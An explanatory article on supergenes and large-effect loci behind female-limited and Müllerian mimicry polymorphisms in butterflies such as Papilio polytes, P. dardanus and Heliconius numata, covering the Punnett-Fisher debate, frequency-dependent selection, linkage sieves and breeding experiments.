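# Supergenes and large-effect loci behind butterfly mimicry polymorphisms

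## Mimetic butterflies and the genetic terms needed to study them

Some butterflies gain protection from birds by resembling another species that birds avoid. Biologists call the avoided species the model and the species that resembles it the mimic. Many mimetic species have a single wing pattern. A few have several distinct forms, called morphs, which differ in wing pattern but fly in the same places and interbreed.

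*Papilio polytes*, the common Mormon, a swallowtail of southern and southeastern Asia, is a long-studied example. All males and some females have a white band across the hindwings. The other females have a white patch in the middle of the hindwing and red spots along its edge. These females resemble the common rose, *Pachliopta aristolochiae*, which is unpalatable to birds, as *The mimetic wing pattern of Papilio polytes butterflies* describes. Alfred Russel Wallace discovered the two female forms in the nineteenth century, according to *Tracing the origin and evolution of supergene mimicry in butterflies*.

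Two plain butterflies can produce a brood in which all the sons and about half the daughters are plain, while the other daughters look like a different species. The two kinds of daughter differ in the colour, size and position of several markings, yet one inherited switch determines which kind a daughter becomes. Geneticists have argued for about a century over how one switch came to control so many differences, and in particular whether the whole pattern evolved abruptly or piece by piece.

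### Batesian and Müllerian mimicry

The common Mormon is edible, so its resemblance to the common rose deceives predators. This is Batesian mimicry, named after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, who described it in 1862. Two other swallowtails discussed here are also Batesian mimics: *Papilio alphenor* of the Philippines, a very close relative of the common Mormon, and *Papilio dardanus* of Africa. *Characterising the Phenotypic Diversity of Papilio dardanus Wing Patterns* calls *P. dardanus* renowned for the diversity of its mimetic females. In all three species, only females are mimics. *Temporal dynamics of the mimetic allele frequency at the doublesex locus* attributes this to heavier predation on females, and adds that female choice and contests between males may keep male colours from changing even where mimicry would help.

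*Heliconius numata*, from the American tropics, differs in that both sexes mimic, and both it and the species it resembles are distasteful. Biologists use the term Müllerian mimicry, after Fritz Müller, when several defended species share a warning pattern. A single population of *H. numata* can hold up to seven morphs, according to *Unravelling the genes forming the wing pattern supergene in the polymorphic butterfly*. *Crossing fitness valleys* (Arias, le Poul and colleagues, 2016) notes that each morph closely matches a local species of *Melinaea*, a distantly related genus. Because birds are not deceived when they avoid these distasteful butterflies, *H. numata* provides good evidence on how coordinated phenotypes arise but none on how deception arises.

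The name *Papilio polytes* is ambiguous in the literature. In *Reproductive Barriers and Genomic Hotspots of Adaptation During Allopatric Species Divergence*, Deshmukh, Baral and colleagues (2025) compared 82 genomes from butterflies traditionally given that name and from their close relatives, and ran mating and hybridisation experiments. The butterflies strongly preferred mates of their own kind, and hybrids between the populations faced further barriers, in some cases after only about 1.5 million years of separation. *Butterflies hid secrets of species evolution behind their mimicry*, an account from NCBS, the Indian institute where the team works, lists the three species as *P. polytes*, *P. alphenor* and *P. theseus* (formerly *P. javanus*). Older papers call all three *P. polytes*, and some well-known experiments published under that name used *P. alphenor*. "Polytes" and "theseus"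 are also names of female morphs.

### Why being common costs a Batesian mimic

Young birds learn to avoid red-spotted butterflies when most of the ones they attack are distasteful common roses. If mimics outnumber roses, most attacks yield a good meal, so birds have less reason to avoid the pattern. Each additional mimic therefore lowers the protection of all the others. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a form does worse as it becomes more common.

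This can keep both kinds of female in one population. Let *p* be the proportion of females that are mimetic, *w*<sub>M</sub>(*p*) the average reproductive success of a mimetic female, and *w*<sub>N</sub> that of a plain one, which for simplicity stays constant. As *p* rises, *w*<sub>M</sub> falls. If *w*<sub>M</sub>(0) > *w*<sub>N</sub>, mimicry spreads when it is rare. If *w*<sub>M</sub>(1) < *w*<sub>N</sub>, plain females increase when nearly all females are mimetic. If both conditions hold, the two kinds do equally well at some intermediate proportion *p*\*, and selection pushes the population back towards it from either side.

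The second condition holds only if mimicry has a disadvantage, because an unprotected mimic would otherwise do no worse than a plain female. The disadvantage could well be that the pattern is conspicuous and birds no longer avoid it. Where models are so common that the condition fails, every female should end up mimetic, and *The status of supergenes in the 21st century* notes that mimicry can become universal in a Batesian species.

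More models should mean a higher *p*\*. Tsurui‐Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency‐dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, tested this on five of the Ryukyu Islands in southern Japan. For each island they calculated the percentage of *P. polytes* females that were mimetic, and the percentage of common roses among roses and mimetic females combined. Islands that differed more in their percentage of roses also differed more in their percentage of mimetic females. The partial correlation was about 0.9 whether they controlled for distance, genetic relatedness or climate. Genetic drift and migration would instead give closely related populations similar percentages of mimics, but the team found no such association.

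Five islands is a small sample, and the mitochondrial DNA used to judge relatedness reflects only the maternal line. The overlap between the two figures is less of a concern than it looks, because mimetic females are in the numerator of one and the denominator of the other, so a miscount would push the figures in opposite directions. In an earlier survey, Uesugi also found that the mimetic share of females on Miyako Island increased rapidly between 1975 and 1989, after the common rose became established there.

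The same process can maintain more than two morphs. A female that resembles a different distasteful species benefits because birds have learned to avoid that species and have not yet met many edible mimics of it. In India and Sri Lanka, a third female morph of *P. polytes*, romulus, resembles *Pachliopta hector*, a relative of the common rose with a different pattern.

In Müllerian mimicry, by contrast, the most common pattern protects best, because every distasteful butterfly that shares it helps teach birds to avoid it. *Balanced polymorphisms and their divergence in a Heliconius butterfly* describes this effect as positive frequency-dependent selection. *H. numata* populations have several patterns, although this selection should favor a single one, as found in most other *Heliconius* populations. Arias and colleagues base their explanation on the *Melinaea* species, whose abundances change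 over short distances. The local frequencies of the *H. numata* morphs follow these changes. Butterflies moving between such places would plausibly maintain several morphs in each population.

Arias and colleagues also measured how often predators attack butterflies with patterns intermediate between two morphs. They set out 5,360 artificial butterflies, with printed paper wings and wax bodies, at eight sites in northern Peru and checked them for beak and jaw marks after 72 hours. Intermediates, modelled on real crosses between morphs, were attacked twice as often as the local morphs. Biologists call a set of poorly surviving forms between two successful ones a fitness valley. The experiment recorded only 268 attacks, and intermediates that closely resembled a local morph shared its protection. Still, butterflies that combine half of one pattern with half of another generally survive poorly,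 so it matters a great deal how the parts of a pattern pass from parent to offspring.

### One wing pattern in genetic terms

In the common Mormon, one stretch of chromosome determines whether a female develops the mimetic hindwing, which has a white patch and red spots, or the plain one. This stretch has two main versions, or alleles, *H* for the mimetic pattern and *h* for the plain one. Every butterfly inherits one copy from each parent and is therefore *HH*, *Hh* or *hh*. Dominance is the degree to which one allele determines the phenotype when the two copies differ. An *Hh* female is as good a mimic as an *HH* female, so *H* is dominant over *h*. Males develop the plain wing whichever alleles they carry. An *Hh* father and an *hh* mother both look plain, and half of their offspring inherit *H*, but only the daughters that inherit it develop the mimetic pattern.

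Dominance can be partial and can vary between parts of the wing. *Evolution of dominance mechanisms at a butterfly mimicry supergene* (Le Poul, Whibley and colleagues, 2014) reports strict dominance in *H. numata* between alleles that occur in the same population, but inconsistent dominance across the wing between alleles from distant populations. Strict dominance keeps butterflies with two different alleles from developing intermediate patterns, which have lower fitness.

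One allele can alter several markings together because some genes control others. A transcription factor is a protein that raises or lowers the activity of particular genes by attaching to DNA. It attaches at cis-regulatory elements (CREs), stretches of non-coding DNA that control when and where a gene on the same chromosome is active. The switch gene is the gene whose alleles decide which morph develops. In *P. polytes* and *P. alphenor* it is *doublesex*, which codes for a transcription factor better known for its role in insect sexual development. *Functional genetic elements of a butterfly mimicry supergene* (VanKuren, Sheikh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two alleles in *P. alphenor* make nearly identical proteins, but that the gene's activity differs, spiking in the wings of young female pupae that carry *H*. A change in a CRE can in this way produce a new wing pattern and leave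 the protein's other functions intact.

Suppose that a mutation on another chromosome makes the red spots larger. This mutation is a modifier, a genetic change that alters a phenotype set by the switch gene. If it works only in females that carry *H*, it is a specific modifier. This is an example of epistasis, in which the effect of one genetic change depends on which others are present.

Suppose that the white patch and the red spots depend on two variants at neighbouring sites on the *H* chromosome. Paired chromosomes exchange segments while a male's sperm are forming, a process called recombination that does not occur in female butterflies. In an *Hh* male, an exchange between the two sites could produce a chromosome with the variant for red spots but not the one for the white patch. If the missing variant is the one that first established the resemblance, a daughter with that chromosome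 may be worse off than a plain sister. According to *The status of supergenes in the 21st century*, she is not a mimic, and the remaining modifier makes her more conspicuous to predators.

The closer together two sites lie, the more tightly linked they are and the less often recombination separates them. An inversion, a chromosome segment that has flipped end to end, keeps sites together much more effectively. Gutiérrez-Valencia, Hughes and colleagues (2020) explain why in *The genomic architecture and evolutionary fates of supergenes*. When a flipped segment pairs with an unflipped one, a single exchange inside it produces eggs or sperm with an unbalanced set of genes. Variants can then cross between the two versions only through double exchanges or gene conversion, in which one chromosome copies a short sequence from the other. Two chromosomes with the same orientation still recombine normally.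 In *P. alphenor* the *H* allele lies in an inversion of about 150,000 DNA letters. The inversion's presence alone does not prove that it helped create the switch because, as Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues warn, such a structural difference can be a consequence of lost recombination as well as a cause.

### Two definitions of a supergene

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that the basis of butterfly mimicry could be a set of genes held together by suppressed recombination. Cyril Darlington and Kenneth Mather coined the word "supergene" in 1949. In this older sense, a supergene is a group of closely linked genes that each make their own contribution to the phenotype and are almost always inherited together. In the common Mormon, for example, one gene might control the white patch and a neighbouring gene the red spots.

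That definition became hard to apply when researchers used genome studies to trace some of the classic switches to alleles of a single gene. In 2014, Thompson and Jiggins proposed a broader definition, which requires "multiple linked functional genetic elements" that together allow a switch between complex phenotypes in a stable local polymorphism. An element can be a whole gene or one of several CREs that regulate the same gene. Gutiérrez-Valencia and colleagues also use this broader definition.

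The choice of definition matters for *P. alphenor*. If *doublesex* is the only gene involved, the region does not meet the older definition, but it still meets the newer one because VanKuren and colleagues found that the mimetic pattern depends on several separate CREs of *doublesex*. A supergene does not need an inversion. For example, Berdan, Flatt and colleagues report in *Genomic architecture of supergenes* (2022) that the mimetic allele of *Papilio memnon*, another Asian swallowtail with female-limited mimicry, has none. A switch consisting of one mutation in one element would not be a supergene under either definition, however large its effect. It would be a large-effect locus, a looser term for any place in the genome where variation substantially changes a phenotype, whether through one mutation or many.

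### Loci, mutations and the first useful step

Much of the confusion about these butterflies comes from treating three questions as one: how many loci control the difference between morphs today, how many mutations produced that difference, and how large an effect the first useful mutation had.

Breeding experiments mainly show how many loci are involved. A cross can detect only genetic differences between the parents, so it misses any modifier that every member of the species already carries, no matter how much that modifier improved the pattern. Offspring inherit tightly linked sites together, so what appears to be one locus may contain one mutation or many.

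Once two alleles stop recombining, each keeps accumulating changes, many of which may not affect the wing. The number of DNA differences between them therefore can't be taken as the number of mutations that produced the mimic. Berdan and colleagues distinguish variants that a supergene captured when it formed from variants that it gained later, and researchers found both in one Atlantic salmon inversion.

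Counting the elements that the pattern needs is more informative. In *P. alphenor* a single locus separates mimetic from plain females, but VanKuren and colleagues found six cis-regulatory elements (CREs) in the mimetic allele that the plain allele lacks. They targeted these elements one at a time and found that four were necessary for the normal mimetic pattern. Because the elements are spread along the inversion, a single mutation is unlikely to have produced them all.

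Even then, the size of the first useful mutation is still an open question. VanKuren and colleagues credit Fisher with the idea that a mutation of large effect switched on a new but imperfect pattern, which modifiers later improved. Six new elements fit that history, but they also fit one in which every mutation contributed a little. To choose between the two, we need to know how birds treat a butterfly that looks only slightly like a common rose.

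## Theory on whether a complex mimic can arise in one mutation

In the early 1900s, most defenders of natural selection believed that each mimetic resemblance had evolved gradually, as birds ate the worse mimics in every generation and left the slightly better ones to breed. In 1915 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett argued that this could not have happened, using *Papilio polytes* as his main example.

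### The case for a single mutation

Punnett relied on broods of *P. polytes* that J. C. F. Fryer had raised over almost two years in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. The females were either plain or one of two mimetic forms, with no intermediates. Punnett reasoned that if the mimic had evolved from the plain form by steps, some of those steps should reappear when the two were crossed. Breeders had seen this in other species. The pale pink sweet pea descends from the wild purple one through several known stages, and crossing the two yields plants that show those stages again. An orange rabbit crossed with a wild grey one has black, tortoiseshell and chocolate grandchildren. Because no such forms appeared in *P. polytes*, Punnett concluded that the intermediate steps had never existed.

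Punnett also doubted that birds could have selected for mimicry gradually. They would have to be fooled easily enough to favour a first, faint resemblance, yet later notice the tiny faults that kept it from being perfect. Different bird species might have driven the two stages, but he knew of no evidence that they did. His own field observations added to his doubts, because at a little distance he found the female that resembles the common rose butterfly easier to confuse with a plain male than with a common rose.

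Selection can't favour a mimic until some predator mistakes it for the model. Punnett inferred that the likeness must have arisen complete, as a "sport", the breeders' word for a sudden hereditary change. He thought natural selection then preserved the likeness and made it common, but did not create it.

This leaves a coincidence to explain, because a random change has to produce a likeness to a distasteful butterfly that lives nearby. Punnett argued that different groups of butterflies share a limited stock of hereditary factors for colour and pattern, so the same combinations recur. He compared them to rabbits, mice and guinea pigs, in which the same agouti, black and chocolate coats occur without any mimicry.

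In 1945, the geneticist Richard Goldschmidt, who believed that single large mutations produce the major changes in evolution, revived the argument that a complex mimic can arise in one mutation. In his version, model and mimic share much of their wing development, and one mutation can switch the mimic's wing to a developmental path that the model already follows. Biologists call such a mutation, which changes several characters at once, a macromutation.

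Goldschmidt's version avoids the objection that the necessary mutations are too unlikely to occur together. If a white patch and red spots need two independent mutations, and each arises in one butterfly in a million, both will arise together in about one in a trillion. But if one gene controls both markings, a single mutation can change both. Shared development makes a broadly similar pattern more likely, although a close match in the size and position of every marking would still take a good deal of luck.

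### Fisher's answer to Punnett

Edward Poulton, the Oxford entomologist who led the defence of gradual selection, had asked Punnett why a Mendelian mutation should act only once in the history of a mimic, and complained that he got no reply. Ronald Fisher turned Poulton's question into a theory. He took up the dispute in *On some objections to mimicry theory; statistical and genetic* (1927) and returned to it in his 1930 book on natural selection.

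Fisher wrote, in a passage quoted in *The status of supergenes in the 21st century*, that the contrast a genetic factor controls after long evolution "may be quite unlike that which it determined at its first appearance". Similarly, in many animals one chromosomal difference decides whether an embryo becomes male or female, but this does not mean that every difference between the sexes arose in one mutation.

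Suppose that the first *H* allele in *P. polytes* gave females only a smudge of red on the hindwing. Mutations elsewhere in the genome then enlarged the smudge, divided it into spots and whitened the middle of the wing, but only in females that carried *H*. If these modifiers all spread through the species, non-mimetic females now carry them too, so a cross between the two forms would not recreate the intermediate stages.

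Punnett's sweet peas and rabbits behaved differently because the wild parent lacked the later changes. The plain *P. polytes* female looks like the ancestor, but her form has had just as long to evolve as the mimetic form, so her offspring can't reveal the steps by which mimicry evolved.

Punnett also argued statistically that mimicry gave these butterflies almost no advantage. Of 155 wild caterpillars that Fryer reared, 66 became males, 49 mimetic females and 40 plain females. Naturalists had described the two mimetic forms in 1758 and 1776, before they described the plain female, so mimics can't have been rare then. Punnett counted about 600 generations since. Using calculations by the Cambridge mathematician H. T. J. Norton, he worked out that a 2% advantage for mimics would have cut the plain form from nearly half of females to about one in 40 over that period, but the plain form had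 not declined.

Norton's calculations assume that the mimics' advantage stays the same however common they become. Under negative frequency-dependent selection, the advantage falls to zero at the equilibrium proportion *p*\*. A population held at *p*\* by strong selection would show the steady numbers that Punnett took as a sign of no selection.

Fisher's argument removes the main genetic reason for believing that the mimetic pattern arose in a single mutation. It does not show that modifiers built the pattern, or explain how the process began. Some first version of *H* had to benefit its carriers before modifiers could improve it.

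### A large first step followed by refinement

That first step is difficult if the ancestor was inconspicuous. Suppose that bright new markings reduce a female's reproductive success by 5% because birds notice her more often, and that being mistaken for a common rose would add 20%. A female that birds mistake for a rose is then 15% better off overall. But a mutation that covers only a tenth of the distance to the model leaves her 5% worse off, because birds notice her without mistaking her for a rose. Selection removes the mutation before a second one can improve the resemblance.

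Bright colours plausibly put an animal at a disadvantage, though the evidence is indirect. Turner (1984) pointed out that most fully day-flying moths have warning colours, while their night-flying relatives are camouflaged. Batesian mimicry is also frequent among butterflies and very rare among caterpillars. Both patterns would be expected if bright colours harm an animal that could otherwise stay hidden more than one that already flies in the open. But Turner was unsure whether warning colours or daytime flight came first in moths.

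The usual compromise between Punnett and the gradualists is that one mutation of large effect produces a rough resemblance, which smaller mutations then improve. The entomologist A. J. Nicholson proposed a version in 1927, the year of Fisher's paper. Leimar, Tullberg and Mallet (2012), in *Mimicry, saltational evolution and the crossing of fitness valleys*, treat the problem as one of moving between peaks on an adaptive landscape, where height represents fitness. The plain pattern sits on one peak and the mimetic pattern on another, with a fitness valley between them. A saltation, or single large mutation, can carry a lineage across the valley. It only has to reach the slope of the second peak, because ordinary selection can move the pattern uphill from there.

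How much the first mutation must change a butterfly's appearance depends on how predators recognise prey. Gamberale-Stille, Balogh and colleagues (2012), in *Feature saltation and the evolution of mimicry*, proposed that predators use particular features to sort prey into categories. A bird that has learned to reject butterflies with red on the hindwing may also reject a new mutant with red there, even if its shape and white markings are wrong. Their evolutionary simulations showed that gaining one such feature can be enough to start Batesian mimicry. They also reconstructed how the first mutants might have looked in several well-known cases. Their theory accounts for the persistence of poor mimics, since predators already place butterflies with the feature in the protected category.

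As the title of *Learning of salient prey traits explains Batesian mimicry evolution* (2018) indicates, Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues attribute the same sequence of events to what predators learn about the most noticeable traits of their prey.

If this is right, a mutation counts as "large" because of how much it changes the bird's response. It could change the butterfly only modestly, for example by putting red pigment in one patch that used to be black. This requirement is much weaker than Punnett's, because the components of a pattern don't all have to arise at once. The first can protect the mutant by making it resemble the model, and the others can evolve later.

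Whether one mutation could produce a mimic also depends on the ancestor's wing pattern. The white patch of the mimetic *P. polytes* female is in the middle of the hindwing, where the plain form has its white band, and Punnett confused the two forms at a distance. The first mimic may have needed little more than some red and a change in an existing marking.

The theory depends on birds judging by single features. If they compare whole patterns, a red patch on an otherwise plain wing might give no protection. The attack rates that Arias and colleagues measured in Peru don't settle this, since their artificial intermediates combined two established warning patterns, whereas the first mimic in a *Papilio* population combined a plain pattern with something new. Franks and Sherratt (2006), in *The evolution of multi-component mimicry*, made a related point about mathematical work on gradual evolution.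 They extended an earlier study by Balogh and Leimar, which had let appearance vary along a single dimension, to mimicry with several components.

Direct tests are difficult because the most important forms no longer exist. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* describes this as a general obstacle to studying complex traits. To address it, the researchers made mimetic forms that no living species has.

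### Why an improvement may have to lie near the switch

Suppose the first step has produced a switch allele *A* that makes its carriers rough mimics, while carriers of the alternative allele *a* stay plain, and negative frequency-dependent selection keeps both alleles in the population. A mutation *B* then arises at another site and makes the red markings larger. This improves a mimic's resemblance but gives a plain butterfly a conspicuous marking that resembles nothing in particular.

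Deborah and Brian Charlesworth worked out what happens to such mutations in 1975. In the version used here, every butterfly is haploid (it has one copy of each gene), and both sexes show the pattern. Before *B* appears, 30% of butterflies carry *A*, and the two morphs do equally well. *B* raises fitness by 0.05 in butterflies with *A* and lowers it by 0.05 in butterflies with *a*.

If *B* is on a different chromosome from the switch, inheritance shuffles the two every generation. About 30% of *B*'s copies are then in mimics and 70% in plain butterflies, so its average effect is

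0.3 × 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.05 = −0.02.

*B* improves the mimic, yet selection eliminates it.

Linkage changes the outcome because it keeps *B* in the company of *A*. The recombination rate *r* is the probability that an offspring inherits the two sites in a new combination. It is 0.5 for unlinked sites and close to 0 for neighbouring ones. Let *x* be the number of copies of *B* in butterflies with *A*, and *y* the number in butterflies with *a*. While *B* is rare, almost all its carriers mate with butterflies that lack it. Of these partners, 70% carry *a* and 30% carry *A*. A copy of *B* that is with *A* therefore ends up with *a* at a rate of 0.7*r* per generation, and a copy that is with *a* moves the other way at a rate of 0.3*r*. When selection and recombination are both weak, the changes per generation are

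Δ*x* = 0.05*x* − 0.7*rx* + 0.3*ry*

Δ*y* = −0.05*y* + 0.7*rx* − 0.3*ry*.

Adding the two lines cancels every term that contains *r*, since recombination moves copies of *B* around without creating or destroying any. The total changes by 0.05(*x* − *y*). So *B* holds steady when exactly half its copies are with *A*, that is, when *x* = *y*. At that point the first line must also be zero, which gives

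0.05 = 0.7*r* − 0.3*r* = 0.4*r*, and therefore *r* = 0.125.

*B* spreads if recombination is low enough that more than half of its copies end up with *A*. Otherwise, most copies end up in plain butterflies, and *B* disappears. The two equations leave out the small products of selection and recombination. Including them lowers the recombination threshold to about 0.11.

For a benefit *s* in mimics, a cost *t* in plain butterflies and a frequency *p* of *A*, the same steps give

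*r* < *st* / [(1 − *p*)*t* − *ps*].

This applies when the expression in square brackets is positive. When it is negative, *B* is beneficial on average and can spread from anywhere in the genome.

A recombination rate of 0.125 is fairly loose linkage. One offspring in eight would have a new combination, and a stretch of chromosome that long can hold many genes. The threshold shrinks in proportion to the effects, so if *B* adds and subtracts only 0.005, it has to lie within a recombination rate of 0.0125 of the switch. A smaller improvement therefore has to arise closer to the switch, provided that it also harms plain butterflies.

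Real butterflies carry two copies of each gene, and in *Papilio* only females are mimics and only males recombine. The two sex differences roughly offset each other, because selection on *B* and recombination each occur in only half the population. Having two copies of each gene is harder to account for, because a female with *A* on one chromosome and *B* on the other could benefit from both. The figure of 0.125 illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of how far apart the sites are in any species.

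Mutations that could improve the mimic arise all over the genome, but selection keeps only those that happen to lie near the switch, a mechanism biologists call a sieve. In the Royal Society's *classic studies on mimicry in butterflies* (2015), Brian Charlesworth traces this reasoning to the supergene hypothesis that Philip Sheppard proposed in 1959.

An older idea was that the genes for the different markings started out scattered and that chromosome rearrangements later brought them together. But rearrangements can only gather variants that persist in the population, and a scattered modifier like *B* would be lost long before a rearrangement could move it. The sieve avoids this problem because the successful mutations were close to the switch from the start.

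Scattered variants can sometimes persist, though. If *B* raised the fitness of mimics by 0.15 and still reduced that of plain butterflies by 0.05, its average effect would be 0.045 − 0.035 = +0.01, and it would spread without linkage. According to *The status of supergenes in the 21st century*, such a modifier can become universal and make the mimicry allele universal too, because plain butterflies are now more conspicuous and do worse. The species would then have one mimetic form and no polymorphism. Species that still have several morphs are therefore a biased sample, likely to lack strong unlinked modifiers with this side effect.

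Selection can still tighten linkage after the sieve has acted. Once *A* and *B* are both polymorphic, recombination keeps producing plain butterflies with *B*'s useless markings. A chromosome on which *A* and *B* stay together produces fewer of these, so an inversion that contains both can spread. Simulations of adaptation to local environments by Schaal and colleagues, which Berdan and colleagues summarise, suggest that such a region can keep growing in importance. The simulated inversions captured a few favourable variants early and gained more later, and they did not need to contain any gene of large effect.

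The sieve assumes that *A* was useful by itself. Weissman (2010) analysed a harder case, in which an adaptation needs one mutation at each of two sites and neither is useful alone. Recombination can bring the two together from different individuals, but it can also separate them again. Low rates can speed up the crossing of this fitness valley compared with no recombination, and higher rates slow it down. Because a population can acquire both mutations even though neither is useful alone, a valley between two forms is weaker evidence for a macromutation than it first appears.

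### Modifiers that affect only the mimic

The argument for linkage depends on the harm that *B* does to plain butterflies. Without this harm, *B*'s average effect in the example is 0.3 × 0.05 = +0.015 at any recombination rate. Fisher's theory relies on specific modifiers like this, which help mimics without harming plain butterflies and so can arise on any chromosome and spread until every member of the species carries them.

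*The status of supergenes in the 21st century*, a review by Deborah Charlesworth, contrasts the two histories. With nonspecific modifiers, both sites stay polymorphic and selection favours closer linkage between them, whereas with specific modifiers only the switch stays polymorphic and suppressing recombination has no advantage. Because both histories involve a succession of mutations, she doesn't see the discovery that a single gene controls the morphs as a major change in how biologists think complex adaptations evolve.

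A modifier can spread even if it also does some harm in plain butterflies. With *A* at 30%, an unlinked modifier that adds 0.05 to the fitness of mimics can spread as long as it lowers the fitness of plain butterflies by less than about 0.021. Such partial specificity seems likely wherever the modifier acts on a process that the switch has already started, since a mutation that enlarges red spots, for example, can have little effect on a wing that makes none.

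The distinction is also hard to draw when the changes are inside the switch gene. A new CRE in the mimetic allele of *doublesex*, like those that VanKuren and colleagues found, is close to the original mutation whether or not it would harm a plain female, so close linkage there isn't evidence for or against the sieve. A test would be to put the later change into a plain butterfly without the earlier ones and see whether birds attack it more.

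### Haldane's sieve

A different sieve, named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, concerns dominance. A new mutation is rare, so nearly every butterfly that has it carries only one copy. If an allele makes up one in a thousand copies of its gene, about one butterfly in 500 carries it, but only one in a million carries two copies. Selection can act on a dominant allele in all of these carriers, but on a fully recessive allele only in those with two copies.

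A rare advantageous form spreads much faster if it is dominant. Norton calculated for Punnett that, with a constant 10% advantage, carriers of a new dominant form would increase from about 0.1% of the population to 2% in 28 generations, whereas a recessive form would need 17,200.

Most new mutations, even useful ones, disappear by chance within a few generations. In a large population, an allele that gives carriers of one copy a small advantage *hs* has a probability of about 2*hs* of surviving, where *s* is the advantage with two copies and *h* runs from 0 for a recessive allele to 1 for a dominant one. If *s* is 0.05, a fully dominant allele has about a 10% chance, and an allele with *h* = 0.1 has about a 1% chance. The alleles that become established should therefore be mostly dominant, even if mutation produces many recessive ones.

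The same reasoning limits which large mutations could have been the first step. The first mimic almost certainly had one copy of the new allele, so the pattern produced by one copy had to deceive birds. A mutation that produces a passable mimic with two copies but a half-formed one with a single copy would start in the fitness valley.

However, an allele that is dominant today may not have been dominant when it arose. Where intermediates survive poorly, selection can also favour later changes that make one allele dominant, as Arias and colleagues propose for *H. numata*. The order in which alleles arose is more informative, and researchers have used it to test Haldane's sieve in *P. polytes*.

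### Observations that could contradict each theory

Punnett's theory is the easiest to refute. If one mutation produced the finished mimic, then introducing that mutation into a non-mimetic butterfly should produce the whole pattern, and removing any other mutation should leave the pattern intact. Finding several mutations that are each necessary would contradict the theory, but not a weaker version in which one mutation produced a rough mimic.

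Fisher's modifiers are harder to detect, because they don't show up in crosses within a population that shares them. In a cross with a population that never had them, the switch allele should produce a poorer mimic, and repeated crossing into that population should make it worse. If the pattern stays perfect on every foreign background, unlinked modifiers probably contributed little to it, unless the foreign populations inherited the same modifiers from a common ancestor.

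The linkage sieve requires at least two functional elements at the switch and predicts that some of them harm plain butterflies when separated from the rest. Unlike the older gathering theory, it also predicts that the same sites are already neighbours in related species that never evolved the polymorphism. If the sites lie on different chromosomes in those species, something must have moved them.

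Deborah Charlesworth adds a test for the classical supergene, in which several mimicry genes became locked together. Any unrelated genes between them should have been locked in too, and should also differ between the morphs' chromosomes. If the differences are confined to one gene, the classical account fails for that species.

Feature saltation predicts that a plain butterfly with one added feature of the model will survive better than an unaltered one wherever the model is common. If birds attack the altered butterfly at least as often as the unaltered one, the first step must have been larger or involved another feature. If protection instead rises smoothly from the faintest resemblance, there was no fitness valley to cross, so mimicry did not need a large first step. Evidence that new morphs are regularly recessive to older ones would count against Haldane's sieve.

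These mathematical models show only what is possible. The calculation with *A* and *B* proves that a useful modifier can fail to spread for lack of linkage, but the 30% and 0.05 are invented, and with other values the same modifier spreads whichever chromosome it is on. Several of the theories could also be true of one species at different times. Its mimicry could begin with a jump, followed by linked changes at the switch and specific modifiers elsewhere.

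## Breeding experiments on how the morphs are inherited

Changes at the switch locus are inherited together, while modifiers on other chromosomes soon separate from it. Breeders can therefore learn roughly where the genes for a pattern lie by crossing two morphs and counting the offspring of each type. For most of the twentieth century, such counts were almost the only evidence on the genetics of mimicry.

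### Telling one switch from two genes

A cross between an *Hh* and an *hh* parent gives equal numbers of mimetic and plain daughters. If both parents are *Hh*, a quarter of the daughters receive *h* from each parent and are plain, so mimetic daughters outnumber plain ones by three to one.

Suppose instead that the pattern depends on two dominant alleles on different chromosomes, *R* for the red spots and *W* for the white patch. If a father with one copy of each mates with a mother who has neither, their daughters are equally likely to have both markings, only the red spots, only the white patch, or neither. If both parents have one copy of each allele, the ratio of these four types is 9:3:3:1, so six daughters in sixteen have only one marking. Even a small brood would reveal this arrangement, because the chance that none of ten daughters from the first cross has only one marking is (1/2)<sup>10</sup>,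 about one in a thousand.

Two genes on the same chromosome are harder to rule out. If the father inherited *R* and *W* together, a daughter has half a pattern only when recombination has separated them, which happens with probability *r*. The chance of finding no such daughter among *n* is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, a breeder needs about 300 daughters if *r* is 1%, and about 30,000 if *r* is 0.01%. Swallowtail breeders could therefore easily rule out scattered genes but were unlikely to detect recombination between two sites within one gene.

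The cross also has to test for recombination in the father, since only males recombine. The breeder can't tell which alleles he carries from his wings, and has to infer them from his relatives.

### Clean morphs within populations, intermediates between them

Cyril Clarke and Philip Sheppard carried out crosses of this kind at the University of Liverpool from the 1950s to the 1970s. Laboratory crosses of *P. dardanus* showed that one locus, also named *H*, determines most of the variation among females (Timmermans, Baxter and colleagues, 2014, *Comparative genomics of the mimicry switch in Papilio dardanus*). Its alleles form a dominance hierarchy. From most recessive to most dominant, five East African morphs rank as *hippocoonides*, *cenea*, *lamborni*, *planemoides* and *poultoni*. Five alleles can pair up in 15 ways, but if dominance is complete, females have only five patterns. Dominance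 is complete for most of the alleles, so they produce no intermediates.

Plain *P. dardanus* females have tails on their hindwings, while mimics in most populations do not. *The status of supergenes in the 21st century* notes that a locus unlinked to *H* controls such differences. In *P. memnon* and one race of *P. polytes*, the mimics are the ones with tails, and the tails are inherited together with the rest of the pattern. Because breeding experiments could detect a second gene in *P. dardanus*, their failure to find separate genes for the main colour differences is more convincing.

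Fryer's early crosses of *P. polytes* suggested simple inheritance. Clarke and Sheppard later attributed the female morphs, including romulus, to a single locus, which they called a supergene, according to *Tracing the origin and evolution of supergene mimicry in butterflies*.

When *P. dardanus* were crossed within a region, females with two different alleles usually looked like one morph or the other, but when the alleles came from different regions, the females were often intermediate. Clarke and Sheppard examined the reason for this difference in *The evolution of dominance under disruptive selection* (1960). Disruptive selection favours two or more distinct forms over anything between them.

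Selection can improve dominance only between alleles that occur in the same population. Where *cenea* and *hippocoonides* fly together, many females inherit one allele for each. A female that resembles neither model is poorly protected, so selection favours any modifier that makes these heterozygotes look fully like *cenea*. On this account, the populations share a switch, but each has evolved its own modifiers, and a hybrid between populations inherits only half of each set.

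Hybrids could be intermediate because the switch alleles themselves changed in each population, so they don't prove that the modifiers are on other chromosomes. Unlinked modifiers still seem plausible, since a modifier that acts only in butterflies with two different switch alleles doesn't need linkage to spread.

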